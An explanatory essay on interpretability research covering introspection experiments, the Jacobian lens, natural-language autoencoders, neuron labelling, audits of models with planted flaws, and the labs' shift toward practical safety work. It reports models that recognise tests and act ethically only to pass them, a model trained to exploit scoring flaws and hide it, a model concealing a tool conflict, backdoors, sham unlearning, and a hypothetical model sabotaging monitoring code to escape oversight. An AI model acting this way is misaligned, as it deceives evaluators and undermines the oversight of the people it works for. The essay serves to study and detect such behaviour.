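A researcher who wants to grade a self-report has to know what was going on inside the model, and in most conversations nobody does. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic got round this by creating the internal state artificially. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, published in October 2025, the main experiment works like this:

1. Ask the model to talk about a word, such as "bread". Record the residual stream just before it replies, and subtract the average over other words. The difference is a vector for bread.
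2. In a new conversation, tell the model that researchers may inject a thought into its activations, and ask whether it detects one.
3. Add the vector to the residual stream at one layer, multiplied by a chosen strength, while the model replies.
4. Count a success only if the model reports a thought before it mentions the word, and then identifies the concept correctly.

The order in the last step matters because the vector can make a model output "bread" whatever the question. A model could begin with "I am thinking about" and continue with "bread" only because the vector raises that word's score. To report a thought before naming it, the model has to compute something about the vector, for instance that it does not fit the conversation.

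With 50 random words, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 percent of trials at the best strength and layer, roughly two thirds of the way through the model. When Lindsey injected nothing, the production models claimed no detections in 100 trials. That is too few trials to rule out a false-alarm rate of 2 or 3 percent, but such a rate would still be far below 20 percent, and guessing would almost never produce the right word. The same vectors didn't make the model say yes more often to unrelated questions that it normally answers with no, so the injections weren't simply making it say yes.

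The ability is fragile. When Lindsey asked "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without explaining the set-up, only 2 of 50 replies suggested that the model had noticed the injection. Some variants of Claude that Anthropic had trained not to refuse requests often claimed to detect injected thoughts when nothing had been injected. Even a successful reply can include details that the experiment can't check, such as a remark that the thought seemed "overly intense".

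In another of Lindsey's experiments, Claude's earlier activations evidently influenced its report, but the report was still false. Lindsey wrote an unrelated word into the conversation as if Claude had said it, then asked whether Claude had meant to. Claude normally called the word an accident. When Lindsey also injected the word's vector at an earlier point, Claude more often said it had intended the word, and in the published examples it made up a reason for having thought of it.

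### What does the model detect?

Other groups repeated the main experiment on open models. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy was 75.2 percent with no background document and 37.9 percent after reading one that encouraged introspection. A smaller Qwen model was more accurate with the document. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that open models could detect an anomaly even when they could not reliably identify the concept, and that they often made one up.

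Lindsey's design also leaves open what a model detects. On every injection trial, the activations have been altered and are also unusual, so a model could report an injection by detecting either. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) separated the two in *Can LLMs Introspect?* by adding trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept, without any injection. Four open models frequently reported an injection on these trials too, even when instructed to distinguish the two cases. This seems closer to detecting that something is unusual than to observing their own activations. The result may not apply to Lindsey's Claude models, which Singh and colleagues could not test because outsiders cannot modify them.

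The same group re-examined an earlier kind of experiment, in which a model sees sentences labelled according to its own activations and has to predict the labels of new sentences. The model could have succeeded by using the content of the sentences, without any self-knowledge. Simple classifiers given only the input embeddings, before any layer had processed them, did as well as the model or better. When Singh and colleagues constructed labels unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label.

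Injection is a better test in this respect because the text contains no trace of the vector. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) discusses a remaining worry that an intervention might cause a correct report by a route that bypasses the state being reported, which Morris and Plunkett call causal bypassing. Detection is fairly safe from this objection because a vector for bread has no direct connection to the idea of an injection.

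*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also traces the detection of injections to computation spread across MLP layers, where some features carry evidence of an anomaly and others act as gates. The ability comes from post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Suppressing the directions associated with refusal improved detection by about 50 percent, so models can detect more than they ordinarily report. Researchers learned this from ablations and from studying features, since a model's correct report of an injection doesn't explain how the model detected it.

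### The part a model can talk about

In July 2026, Anthropic published a more general account of what its models can report. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Shone and Dunlap later used to read single neurons. For each layer ℓ, the lens is a matrix:

J<sub>ℓ</sub> = E[∂h<sub>final,t′</sub> / ∂h<sub>ℓ,t</sub>]

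Here h<sub>ℓ,t</sub> is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t. The derivative measures how a small change there affects the final layer's stream at the same or a later position t′. The average E runs over positions and a thousand prompts, which removes effects specific to one context. To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by J<sub>ℓ</sub> and apply the model's usual unembedding. This gives a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model output, now or later.

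Only about 25 of these word vectors are meaningfully active at once, and together they account for less than 10 percent of the variance in the activations. The researchers call this part of the model's representations the J-space. To test whether it has a special role in reporting, they split each concept's vector into a J-space part, which carried 6 to 7 percent of the variance, and a remainder. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, for example, and name it, while they swapped one sport for another in just one of the two parts. Swapping the J-space part put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for the remainder.

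Claude also reasons with these representations. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it answers 8, and "spider" appears in the lens although neither the question nor the answer contains the word. Replacing the "spider" vector with the "ant" vector changed the answer to 6. On 50 such two-step questions, swaps like this produced the matching answer 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5.

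Plenty of computation bypasses the J-space, however. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the lens while it read one of several questions:

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
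| Say whether a French sentence interrupts it | Yes | Yes |

The model must represent the language in some form to continue the passage, but that form is not the one it reports from.

An experiment on line breaks separates a model's report from the process behind its behavior even more clearly. When Claude continues a text with lines of a fixed width, it breaks them in about the right place, and no numbers appear in the lens. When asked how long a line is, it answers 46, and numbers do appear. Changing every count in the forties to one in the sixties changed the answer to 65 but did not move the line breaks. So Claude can report a correct count while a separate process uses the count to break lines. This is a more serious problem than an occasional false answer for anyone hoping to learn how a model works by asking it.

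Claude does not always say what is in the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, then made its reply begin with the option it had rejected. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens, yet in 88 percent of cases the model argued for the rejected option.

The lens can identify only concepts that fit in one token, and the researchers cannot make sense of some of its readings. It also lists concepts, such as "spider", "legs" and "eight", without showing how they are related. The researchers do not yet know how a concept gets into the J-space.

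### Training models to explain themselves

Models may be poor at describing themselves because nothing in training checks their descriptions against the facts, and one remedy is to add that check. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to say what a feature encodes, how internal activations affect one another, and which parts of the input influenced the output. Tens of thousands of examples were enough for the models to do reasonably well on new questions. A model trained to explain itself generally did better than another model trained to explain it, even when the other model was considerably more capable.

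That advantage is good evidence that a model's access to its own internals can be useful. But the correct answers used in training came from existing interpretability methods. If a method mislabels a feature, training teaches the model to repeat the mistake with confidence. Self-explanation of this kind could make interpretability much easier to apply, but it can't replace the methods that supplied the answers.

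Plunkett and colleagues, whose work both Lindsey and Singh's group discuss, trained GPT-4o to make choices by giving randomly chosen weights to different attributes, so they knew what an accurate self-report would be. The model could then report those weights fairly accurately without having seen its own choices. This is about as close as a self-report has come to describing how a model decides. Even so, the model may have stored a fact about itself during training instead of observing its decision as it happened, and the weights show how much each attribute counted, not how the network combined them.

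### Putting activations into words

Another approach leaves the original model out of the conversation and trains a separate one to describe its activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used two networks, both starting as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives one activation vector h, without the text it came from, and writes a description z. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Training reduces

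loss = E‖h − AR(z)‖<sup>2</sup>

where AR(z) is the rebuilt vector. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement, which makes descriptions more likely if they lead to a good reconstruction.

When the researchers started from plain copies, the verbaliser wrote nonsense. So they first trained both networks on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a text. The reconstructions explained 30 to 40 percent of the variance in the activations after this warm-up, and 60 to 80 percent after the main training. The summaries had a lasting influence on the style of the descriptions, and the researchers acknowledge that the summaries also introduce biases of unknown size.

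A good reconstruction does not guarantee a true description, because the two networks could have developed a private code. The team tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The researchers also edited descriptions to change the model's behaviour. They repeated the couplet about the carrot with Claude Opus 4.6, whose description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house", rebuilt a vector from each version, and added the difference to the model's activations. The line then ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time. A second test is more convincing because the edit did not contain the answer. A system prompt had told Opus that even numbers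 earned a reward, and Opus gave even numbers when the user asked for odd ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made Opus give odd numbers more often.

Individual details are much less reliable. For text about Korean historical records, one description mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle that does not appear in the text. False claims were common and did not become rarer with training. The training objective does little to discourage them, since naming the wrong source from the right dynasty may rebuild nearly the same vector. Claims were more often true when they concerned the general theme rather than details, or when they recurred at neighbouring positions. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could measure this only for claims about the input, which can be checked against the text. The error rate is unknown for claims about what the model believes or intends,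 which are the ones people most want to rely on.

Despite this, the method was useful in audits. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one case it answered in Russian, and the only obvious cue in the prompt was the word "vodka". But the descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared, and replacing it with "champagne" didn't stop the Russian reply. The team therefore suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and they found such examples in the data.

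They also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised tests without saying so. They took descriptions at 50 random positions in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description mentioned an evaluation. The method flagged more than 5 percent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced a suspicion. It also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. Making test prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate, as expected if the descriptions track the model's suspicion. But on a test that tempted the model to commit blackmail, the method found less suspicion than the model had openly expressed, so a low rate is weak evidence that the model was unaware.

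In a harder exercise, AI agents investigated a version of Claude that Anthropic had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it did so. Agents with the descriptions sometimes found the underlying motive without seeing the training data. The website Noqta gives their success rate as 12 to 15 percent, compared with less than 3 percent for baselines. They were not much better than other agents at listing the odd behaviours the motive caused. Descriptions from a layer near the middle of the model mentioned the scoring system's flaws in general, while those from two thirds of the way through mentioned only particular biases.

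### From contents to steps

Most of these methods show what a model represents at some point, and a series of such readings can look like an account of a computation. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. Patching confirmed that the values mattered at those depths. These readings outline the computation and are much quicker to get than an attribution graph. But they don't show how the model did each step, which is what Claude got wrong in its account of 36 + 59. The lens could show 21 whether the model had carried the 1 from 4 + 7 or combined a rough estimate with a last digit.

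Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their method has the same limit: it does not reveal the algorithms a model implements. The verbaliser is itself a language model that can make inferences, so it may describe something that was never in the activation. Nobody can tell which part of a vector led to which claim.

One case shows how fast natural-language descriptions and slower attribution graphs can work together. Researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum and a code execution tool rigged to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and had looked back at that answer. They also referred to deception, but only at the point where Opus gave its answer, so the researchers did not interpret this as a plan to deceive. The researchers then made an attribution graph, which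 showed attention going to both numbers, but more strongly to the one Opus had computed. The descriptions had given them a good, readable hypothesis, and the graph added evidence about which number had determined the answer and by what route.

The independent check does not always have to be a circuit. Finding the faulty training examples was enough to explain the Russian replies, and exchanging one vector was enough to show that the concept mattered in the spider question. Faster methods can therefore reveal something important about a model's internal state. The argument for slow reverse engineering is much stronger when it concerns mechanisms, because none of these faster methods has yet recovered the operations behind an answer without borrowing from the slower work. Nobody has yet measured how often their claims about a model's beliefs and intentions are wrong.

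Some of what matters for safety may also be impossible to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a hidden backdoor, a phrase that triggers harmful behaviour. The model may be unable to state the phrase even when mechanistic methods can detect it. They call this concern speculative and say it has not obstructed their audits so far. But auditors who relied only on verbal descriptions would have no obvious way to notice what the descriptions left out.

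## Labour, coverage and practical use

A verbal description of an activation takes seconds to read, but Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* puts the human effort needed for an attribution graph at a few hours, even for a prompt of only tens of words. Few circuit papers give even that much information about the work behind them, so any account of the labour has to rely mostly on publication dates, author lists and passing remarks.

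### What the results cost in time and people

| Published | Work | Network | Authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | *Zoom In* | InceptionV1 | 6 |
| June 2020 | *Curve Detectors* | InceptionV1 | 6 |
| December 2021 | Elhage and colleagues | Transformers with up to two layers | 25 |
| November 2022 | Wang and colleagues | GPT-2 small | 5 |
| January 2023 | Nanda and colleagues | One-layer transformer for modular addition | 5 |
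| March 2025 | Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 27 |
| November 2026 | Tigges and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 5 |

The dates and author counts are reliable but are poor measures of effort. The 2021 paper lists 25 authors, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a company's author list can include people who built the software as well as those who analysed the weights. Lindsey and colleagues list 27 authors but mark only seven as core contributors. Wang's team of five found the indirect-object circuit in a model that anyone could download.

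The best-documented misjudgement of effort is still the one in *Curve Detectors*, where a planned week became months of work on ten neurons. A transcoder-based graph takes an afternoon, but this is a smaller improvement than it looks because the graph covers only one prompt, while the account of the curve detectors applies to any image. The afternoon also excludes the time spent training the transcoder and the years of earlier work on methods.

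Failed attempts add to the labour. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If reading a graph takes, say, three hours whether or not it yields insight, each useful graph requires about twelve hours of reading. Graphs take much less work to make than to read. At three hours each, the 7,000 graphs that people had generated on Neuronpedia by August 2025 would take one full-time reader more than ten years, though graphs of small models are probably quicker to read.

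Some interpretability work taught researchers little because they were measuring the wrong thing. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, says that Google DeepMind's team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and did not learn much in the first half of the year. The team kept improving how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations at a given level of sparsity, but nobody knew how accurate they needed to be or what greater accuracy would make possible. The team learned much more once it tried using them for particular tasks.

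### How much of a model anyone understands

Jacob Hilton, an alignment researcher who formerly worked at OpenAI, has estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of a frontier model. The field has not agreed on a unit for measuring this, so the figure is best taken as an informed impression. If the unit is the weight, 0.01 percent of a model with a trillion weights is 100 million weights, slightly fewer than GPT-2 small has. Nobody has explained all of GPT-2 small, so Hilton's figure is easy to believe if it counts weights.

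Counting features gives a higher estimate of coverage. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. That would put the share found at 3 percent at most. About 65 percent of the features in the largest dictionary never became active, so the usable share would be closer to 1 percent. But the billion is a guess, and the number of features found depends partly on dictionary size because of feature splitting.

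Another approach is to replace the model's activations with the researchers' reconstruction of them and measure how much worse the model performs. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated the damage from inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a language model's residual stream. The model usually predicted text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. Studying circuits of SAE features would require inserting SAEs at several layers, which could do more damage.

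Researchers often reported a more flattering measure, called loss recovered:

loss recovered = (L<sub>zero</sub> − L<sub>SAE</sub>) / (L<sub>zero</sub> − L<sub>model</sub>)

Here L is the prediction error when the activations are set to zero, rebuilt by the SAE or left unchanged. If these errors were 10, 3.3 and 3 (invented values), the SAE would recover 6.7 / 7, or 96 percent, of the error added by setting the activations to zero. But under Kaplan's scaling law, a model with an error of 3.3 needs only about 15 percent of the compute of a model with an error of 3. The 96 percent is high mainly because setting the activations to zero increases the error so much.

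A given rise in error also matters more in a better model. Bushnaq notes that a rise from 1.5 to 2 is a lot worse than one from 4.5 to 5. By the same law, the first corresponds to a roughly 300-fold drop in compute and the second to an eightfold drop.

Leo Gao of OpenAI, replying to Bushnaq, agreed that compute was the better scale and said that loss recovered gives "misleadingly big numbers". Gao would also measure whether researchers can state necessary and sufficient conditions for each feature to activate. In the same discussion, Nanda thought converting to compute was reasonable in principle but hard, because researchers first need the right scaling curve for the model.

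None of these numbers is comparable with Cammarata's estimate that about 90 percent of the neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main function. In smaller sets that Goodfire examined more closely, he estimates from strong activations that about 97 percent of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures. Cammarata also calls the retrained InceptionV1 the first non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands, whereas Olah said in 2020 that no one understood any. This is a striking change, but it remains Cammarata's impression until somebody tests that understanding on the whole network, for example by predicting the effects of edits.

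Labelling most of a network's neurons can still leave much of its behaviour unexplained. If a behaviour depends on 20 neurons and each label has an independent 90 percent chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is only about 12 percent. The labels also leave out how the neurons combine.

Arora and colleagues controlled subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B with around a hundred of its 450,000 neurons. A researcher could therefore understand a good deal about one behaviour while nearly all the model's neurons remained unlabelled. Common behaviours are also easier to find and test than rare ones, so the number of explained behaviours is a poor guide to how well researchers understand the rare, dangerous ones.

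How much coverage is enough depends on what people want it for. Wiblin's summary of the July 2025 interview with Nanda suggests that picking up 90 percent of a model's concepts 90 percent of the time, combined with other techniques, should help people get by. Taken literally, this would miss about a fifth of the concepts in use. That may be acceptable if the misses are random, but they probably aren't. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused the scrambled request for a password-stealing macro, the transcoder failed on nearly all the words that mattered.

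### From GPT-4 to research agents

If labelling is slow, a language model can do it. In 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*. The procedure had three steps:

1. Show GPT-4 passages that activate a neuron, with the activation at each token, and ask for a short explanation.
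2. Give a simulator only the explanation, and have it predict the neuron's activation at each token.
3. Score the explanation by how closely the predictions follow the real activations.

Just over 1,000 neurons, about a third of 1 percent, had explanations that scored at least 0.8 out of 1. Cammarata's figure of 1.7 percent for the same project is based on the project's most generous measure. Explanations written by human contractors also scored poorly, so GPT-4's ability to write explanations was not the only problem. Shone and Dunlap list the poor fit of these explanations among the reasons researchers moved away from neurons.

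GPT-4 had to explain a neuron from a fixed set of passages. Tigges and colleagues used research agents that run experiments on a neuron and then describe it. If an agent's hypothesis is that a neuron detects mentions of Colorado, it can test the neuron on mentions of other states, much as Cammarata's team drew curves to test neuron 3b:379. The judge model scored highly with these descriptions, which suggests that people no longer have to label strong activations by hand.

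The 2023 and 2026 scores are not directly comparable, so they don't show that automatic labelling became fifty times better. GPT-2 XL has a different activation function from the Qwen models, and the researchers used different tests. The 2023 score also counted weak activations, while the best 2026 results are for strong ones (above a neuron's 97th percentile or below its 3rd), which carry most of the neuron's influence. Only running both methods on the same network would show how much the agents contributed.

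Both projects also use language models to check descriptions written by language models. If the two models make the same mistake, a wrong description may pass. The synthesis test guards against this better than a model's judgment does, because its result depends on whether the real neuron fires on the new text.

People still do much of the work after labelling. They choose which neurons or features to show and how to group them, as Arora's and Ameisen's teams did. They also decide which behaviour to study and what would count as a refutation.

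This is changing, and Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) counts the use of agents to carry out investigations among the field's successes. But an agent's conclusion still needs to be checked against something the agent could not have guessed or remembered. GPT-5, for example, remembered the indirect-object circuit.

### Audits with a known answer

Researchers can test whether interpretability tools help in practice by planting a flaw in a model and asking people who don't know what it is to look for it. Amodei describes an exercise at Anthropic in which a red team introduced a problem and several blue teams investigated. More than one blue team succeeded, and some of them used interpretability tools productively.

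Samuel Marks and colleagues, who ran the exercise, reported in March 2025 that three of the four teams had found the flaw. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth, which failed, could only query the model. Access to the training data, rather than interpretability, could explain much of the difference, because a team that can search the data may find the documents that taught the model its hidden aim without studying the model's activations.

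Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made a better comparison in their later exercise with AI agents, some of which found the planted motive without the training data. The success rate was 12 to 15 percent, which is still low for an audit. Ten independent attempts would have a 72 to 80 percent chance of finding the motive at least once, but an auditor who did not already know the answer would have to decide which of up to ten conflicting reports to believe.

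Single neurons can help with audits too. In the second part of their work on neurons, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. Their test models included some with backdoors and some with emergent misalignment, where training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more widely. Others had gone through subliminal learning, where a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the text seems unrelated to that trait.

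The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. Shone and Dunlap also found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons had already acquired. Auditors can therefore use what they know about neurons in the original model to interpret what changed. This approach doesn't help much when they have no earlier version to compare with the fine-tuned model.

Neurons detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This is unsurprising, because training can weight every part of an activation to best separate harmful from harmless text, while a neuron's response is already fixed. But neurons don't need labelled examples, so they may be useful for detecting a new kind of misuse before anyone has collected any. Neurons also worked about as well as trained methods for steering a model's behaviour.

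Shone and Dunlap's most useful result may be about unlearning, or training a model to forget dangerous knowledge. They examined public models that developers had trained to forget material related to WMDP-cyber, a set of questions about hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, although lower accuracy on the questions would normally count as success. The unlearning that generalised seemed to work like a backdoor, with certain inputs triggering the failure to answer.

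Someone testing a model only from outside could easily mistake hidden knowledge for missing knowledge. They might still catch the mistake by recovering the knowledge with more training or a clever prompt. Looking inside the model also offers an explanation of why the usual score was misleading.

In all these audits the answer is known, so researchers can measure exactly how often a method works, which they can't do with an ordinary model. But a flaw deliberately trained into a model may leave clearer traces than one that develops by accident, so success with planted flaws is only moderate evidence that a method will find natural ones.

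### Before release and after incidents

Anthropic's assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the most often cited practical success. Before release, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to zero. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

Jack Lindsey's team made a steering vector by taking the difference in activations between two prompts, one along the lines of "you're in a test" and one along the lines of "you are talking to a real user":

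v = x<sub>test</sub> − x<sub>real</sub>

They then subtracted this vector from the model's activations during the tests, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 percent. Sparse autoencoders, which researchers had hoped would supply cleaner directions, did no better than the vector from this single pair of prompts.

The 8 percent is only a rough estimate of how Sonnet behaves when it believes a situation is real. Google DeepMind says the vector only partly solved the problem, so the true rate could be higher. It also warns that it is hard to tell whether such an intervention has removed the model's awareness of being tested or changed its behaviour in some other way. Even so, the experiment gave Anthropic good reason not to trust the seemingly excellent score of zero.

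This may not count as reverse engineering, because nobody traced how Sonnet recognises a test or how that recognition changes its choices. DeepMind itself says the work was not mechanistic interpretability, though it used skills that interpretability researchers had developed. In Anthropic's later audit of Opus 4.6, researchers also found a fix without identifying a circuit, after verbal descriptions led them to faulty training examples.

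Interpretability researchers increasingly investigate incidents that have already happened. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) mentions cyberattacks by AI on real people and systems, and attempts by AI to cover up disallowed actions. Anthropic's team has helped investigate several cybersecurity incidents, including one during testing by the UK's AI Security Institute. These investigations often depend on finding out what the model was representing when it acted and which parts of its situation influenced its decision.

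Nanda gives a hypothetical example of why this matters. Suppose a model puts a serious security hole in the code that a company uses to monitor its AI systems. The model may have been trying to escape oversight, or it may have been confused. The company is unlikely to respond properly unless somebody can make a rigorous case for what happened and why. A full account of the network would help, but so would simpler evidence, such as the smallest change to the prompt that stops the behaviour.

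### The laboratories change their aims

Amodei's 2025 essay set Anthropic the goal that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". He wanted a "brain scan" that could reveal deception, power-seeking and weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit. Without one, he argued, people could not rule out such problems, because a deceptive model cannot be trusted to reveal itself in conversation. He also argued that interpretability had to mature quickly, because AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027.

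Amodei also writes in the essay that he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. The 2027 goal was therefore ambitious even by his own estimate. With 2027 about to begin, the agents' low success rate at finding a planted motive suggests that reliable detection of most problems is still some way off.

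In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that it had given up complete reverse engineering as its main goal. It now starts from a problem that it considers important for making advanced AI go well, then looks for a proxy task that can be measured on today's models and tracks progress on that problem. One such task is suppressing Sonnet 4.5's awareness that it is being tested. The team wants researchers to try simple methods such as prompting, steering and probes first, and to build new ones only if those fail. Researchers may still explore out of curiosity, but the team aims to end the exploration after two weeks and look for a task that can show whether it found anything.

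DeepMind's reasons are partly about AI and partly about interpretability. Models now do things worth studying, such as recognising tests, that earlier models did not. At the same time, the team was disappointed with what ambitious work had achieved, including its own. It lists several obstacles:

- Sparse autoencoders leave a significant error that shows no sign of going away.
- Models can compensate for removed parts, as GPT-2 small did with its backup name movers, which makes interventions hard to interpret.
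- Models increasingly work through long chains of sampled text, conversations and tool calls, so a single pass through the network is a shrinking part of what people need to explain.
- Networks designed to be interpretable show no sign of becoming cheap enough for frontier use.

The DeepMind team also wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and thinks artificial general intelligence is likely enough within two to five years to favour quick results. Researchers who are confident that it is much further away have less reason to hurry, but the team would still recommend objective tests to them, because researchers can easily fool themselves without such tests.

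Anthropic's team described a similar change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey writes that the team had mainly aimed to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the past year it had moved towards work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its priorities now include detecting misalignment that models do not put into words and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalise, but at several levels of abstraction. Anthropic's page about the team contrasts its early work mapping mechanisms with its present work applying its methods to real models.

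DeepMind stresses disappointing progress, but Lindsey focuses on how urgently safety work now needs interpretability. One reason is that companies rely heavily on reading models' written reasoning, and models are getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If the trend continues, monitors will need to inspect activations directly. They can do that with a probe, without knowing the circuit that produced the activations, so the trend strengthens the case for looking inside models but not necessarily for reverse engineering them.

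### The case for carrying on

DeepMind calls ambitious reverse engineering one bet among several and does not ask everyone to stop, but it argues that an additional researcher would probably do more good by working on safety-related tasks. It also wants ambitious work to be judged like all other work, by whether it helps with tasks.

*the pragmatic interpretability trap*, an essay written in reply, objects to that standard. It argues that interpretability is resource-intensive, and that black-box methods that skip it can compete on the same tasks. If researchers keep only the work that beats other methods, they will select for whatever improves the score, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. The essay cites natural-language descriptions of activations as work that fails by both standards. It concludes that researchers should commit either to understanding the model or to improving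 the metric.

The Sonnet 4.5 case shows why the worry is reasonable. On that task, a method built on years of work on features did worse than a single subtraction, and a laboratory that funded only the best-performing method would have stopped working on features. But the essay's choice is too stark, because DeepMind allows proxy tasks that test understanding directly, such as predicting which small edit to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving, or finding a hidden goal in a model that somebody else trained. A correct account of the mechanism should help with those tasks. DeepMind also recognises that people can optimise too hard for a proxy. A lie detector that only detects a model thinking "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

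Gao defended the ambitious programme in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, the 2025 essay that compares a mechanistic account to a debugger. He thinks claims that the programme is dead are exaggerated, and points to circuits that have become simpler and more faithful, including those in OpenAI's sparse models. These circuits give the programme its own measure of progress, which is how small a circuit can be and still do the task when everything else is ablated. That measure addresses DeepMind's complaint about weak feedback better than its complaint about the resources required, since the sparse models are still tiny and take a lot of compute to train for their ability.

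Cammarata's defence came a year after DeepMind's announcement and challenges one of its premises. He thinks the field turned to extracting features with a second network only because it assumed that networks were tangled. If he is right, the extraction methods are responsible for much of the disappointment. Studying neurons directly creates no reconstruction error, which would remove the first obstacle on DeepMind's list.

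Readable neurons would not remove the other obstacles. Models would still compensate for ablations, and agents would still need long chains of tool calls. Cammarata hopes that researchers can now do ordinary science on networks quickly, with agents running experiments at a scale no human team could manage. That would reduce the human labour of reverse engineering more than any single result about neurons, but only if agents can explain how neurons work together as well as they can describe individual ones.

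Two leading teams have moved towards practical work, which also affects DeepMind's argument about the additional researcher. As more people leave ambitious work, its most promising parts are more likely to go unexplored, and an additional researcher there becomes more valuable. Commercial interest may partly offset this shift. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire in 2026 about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's research.
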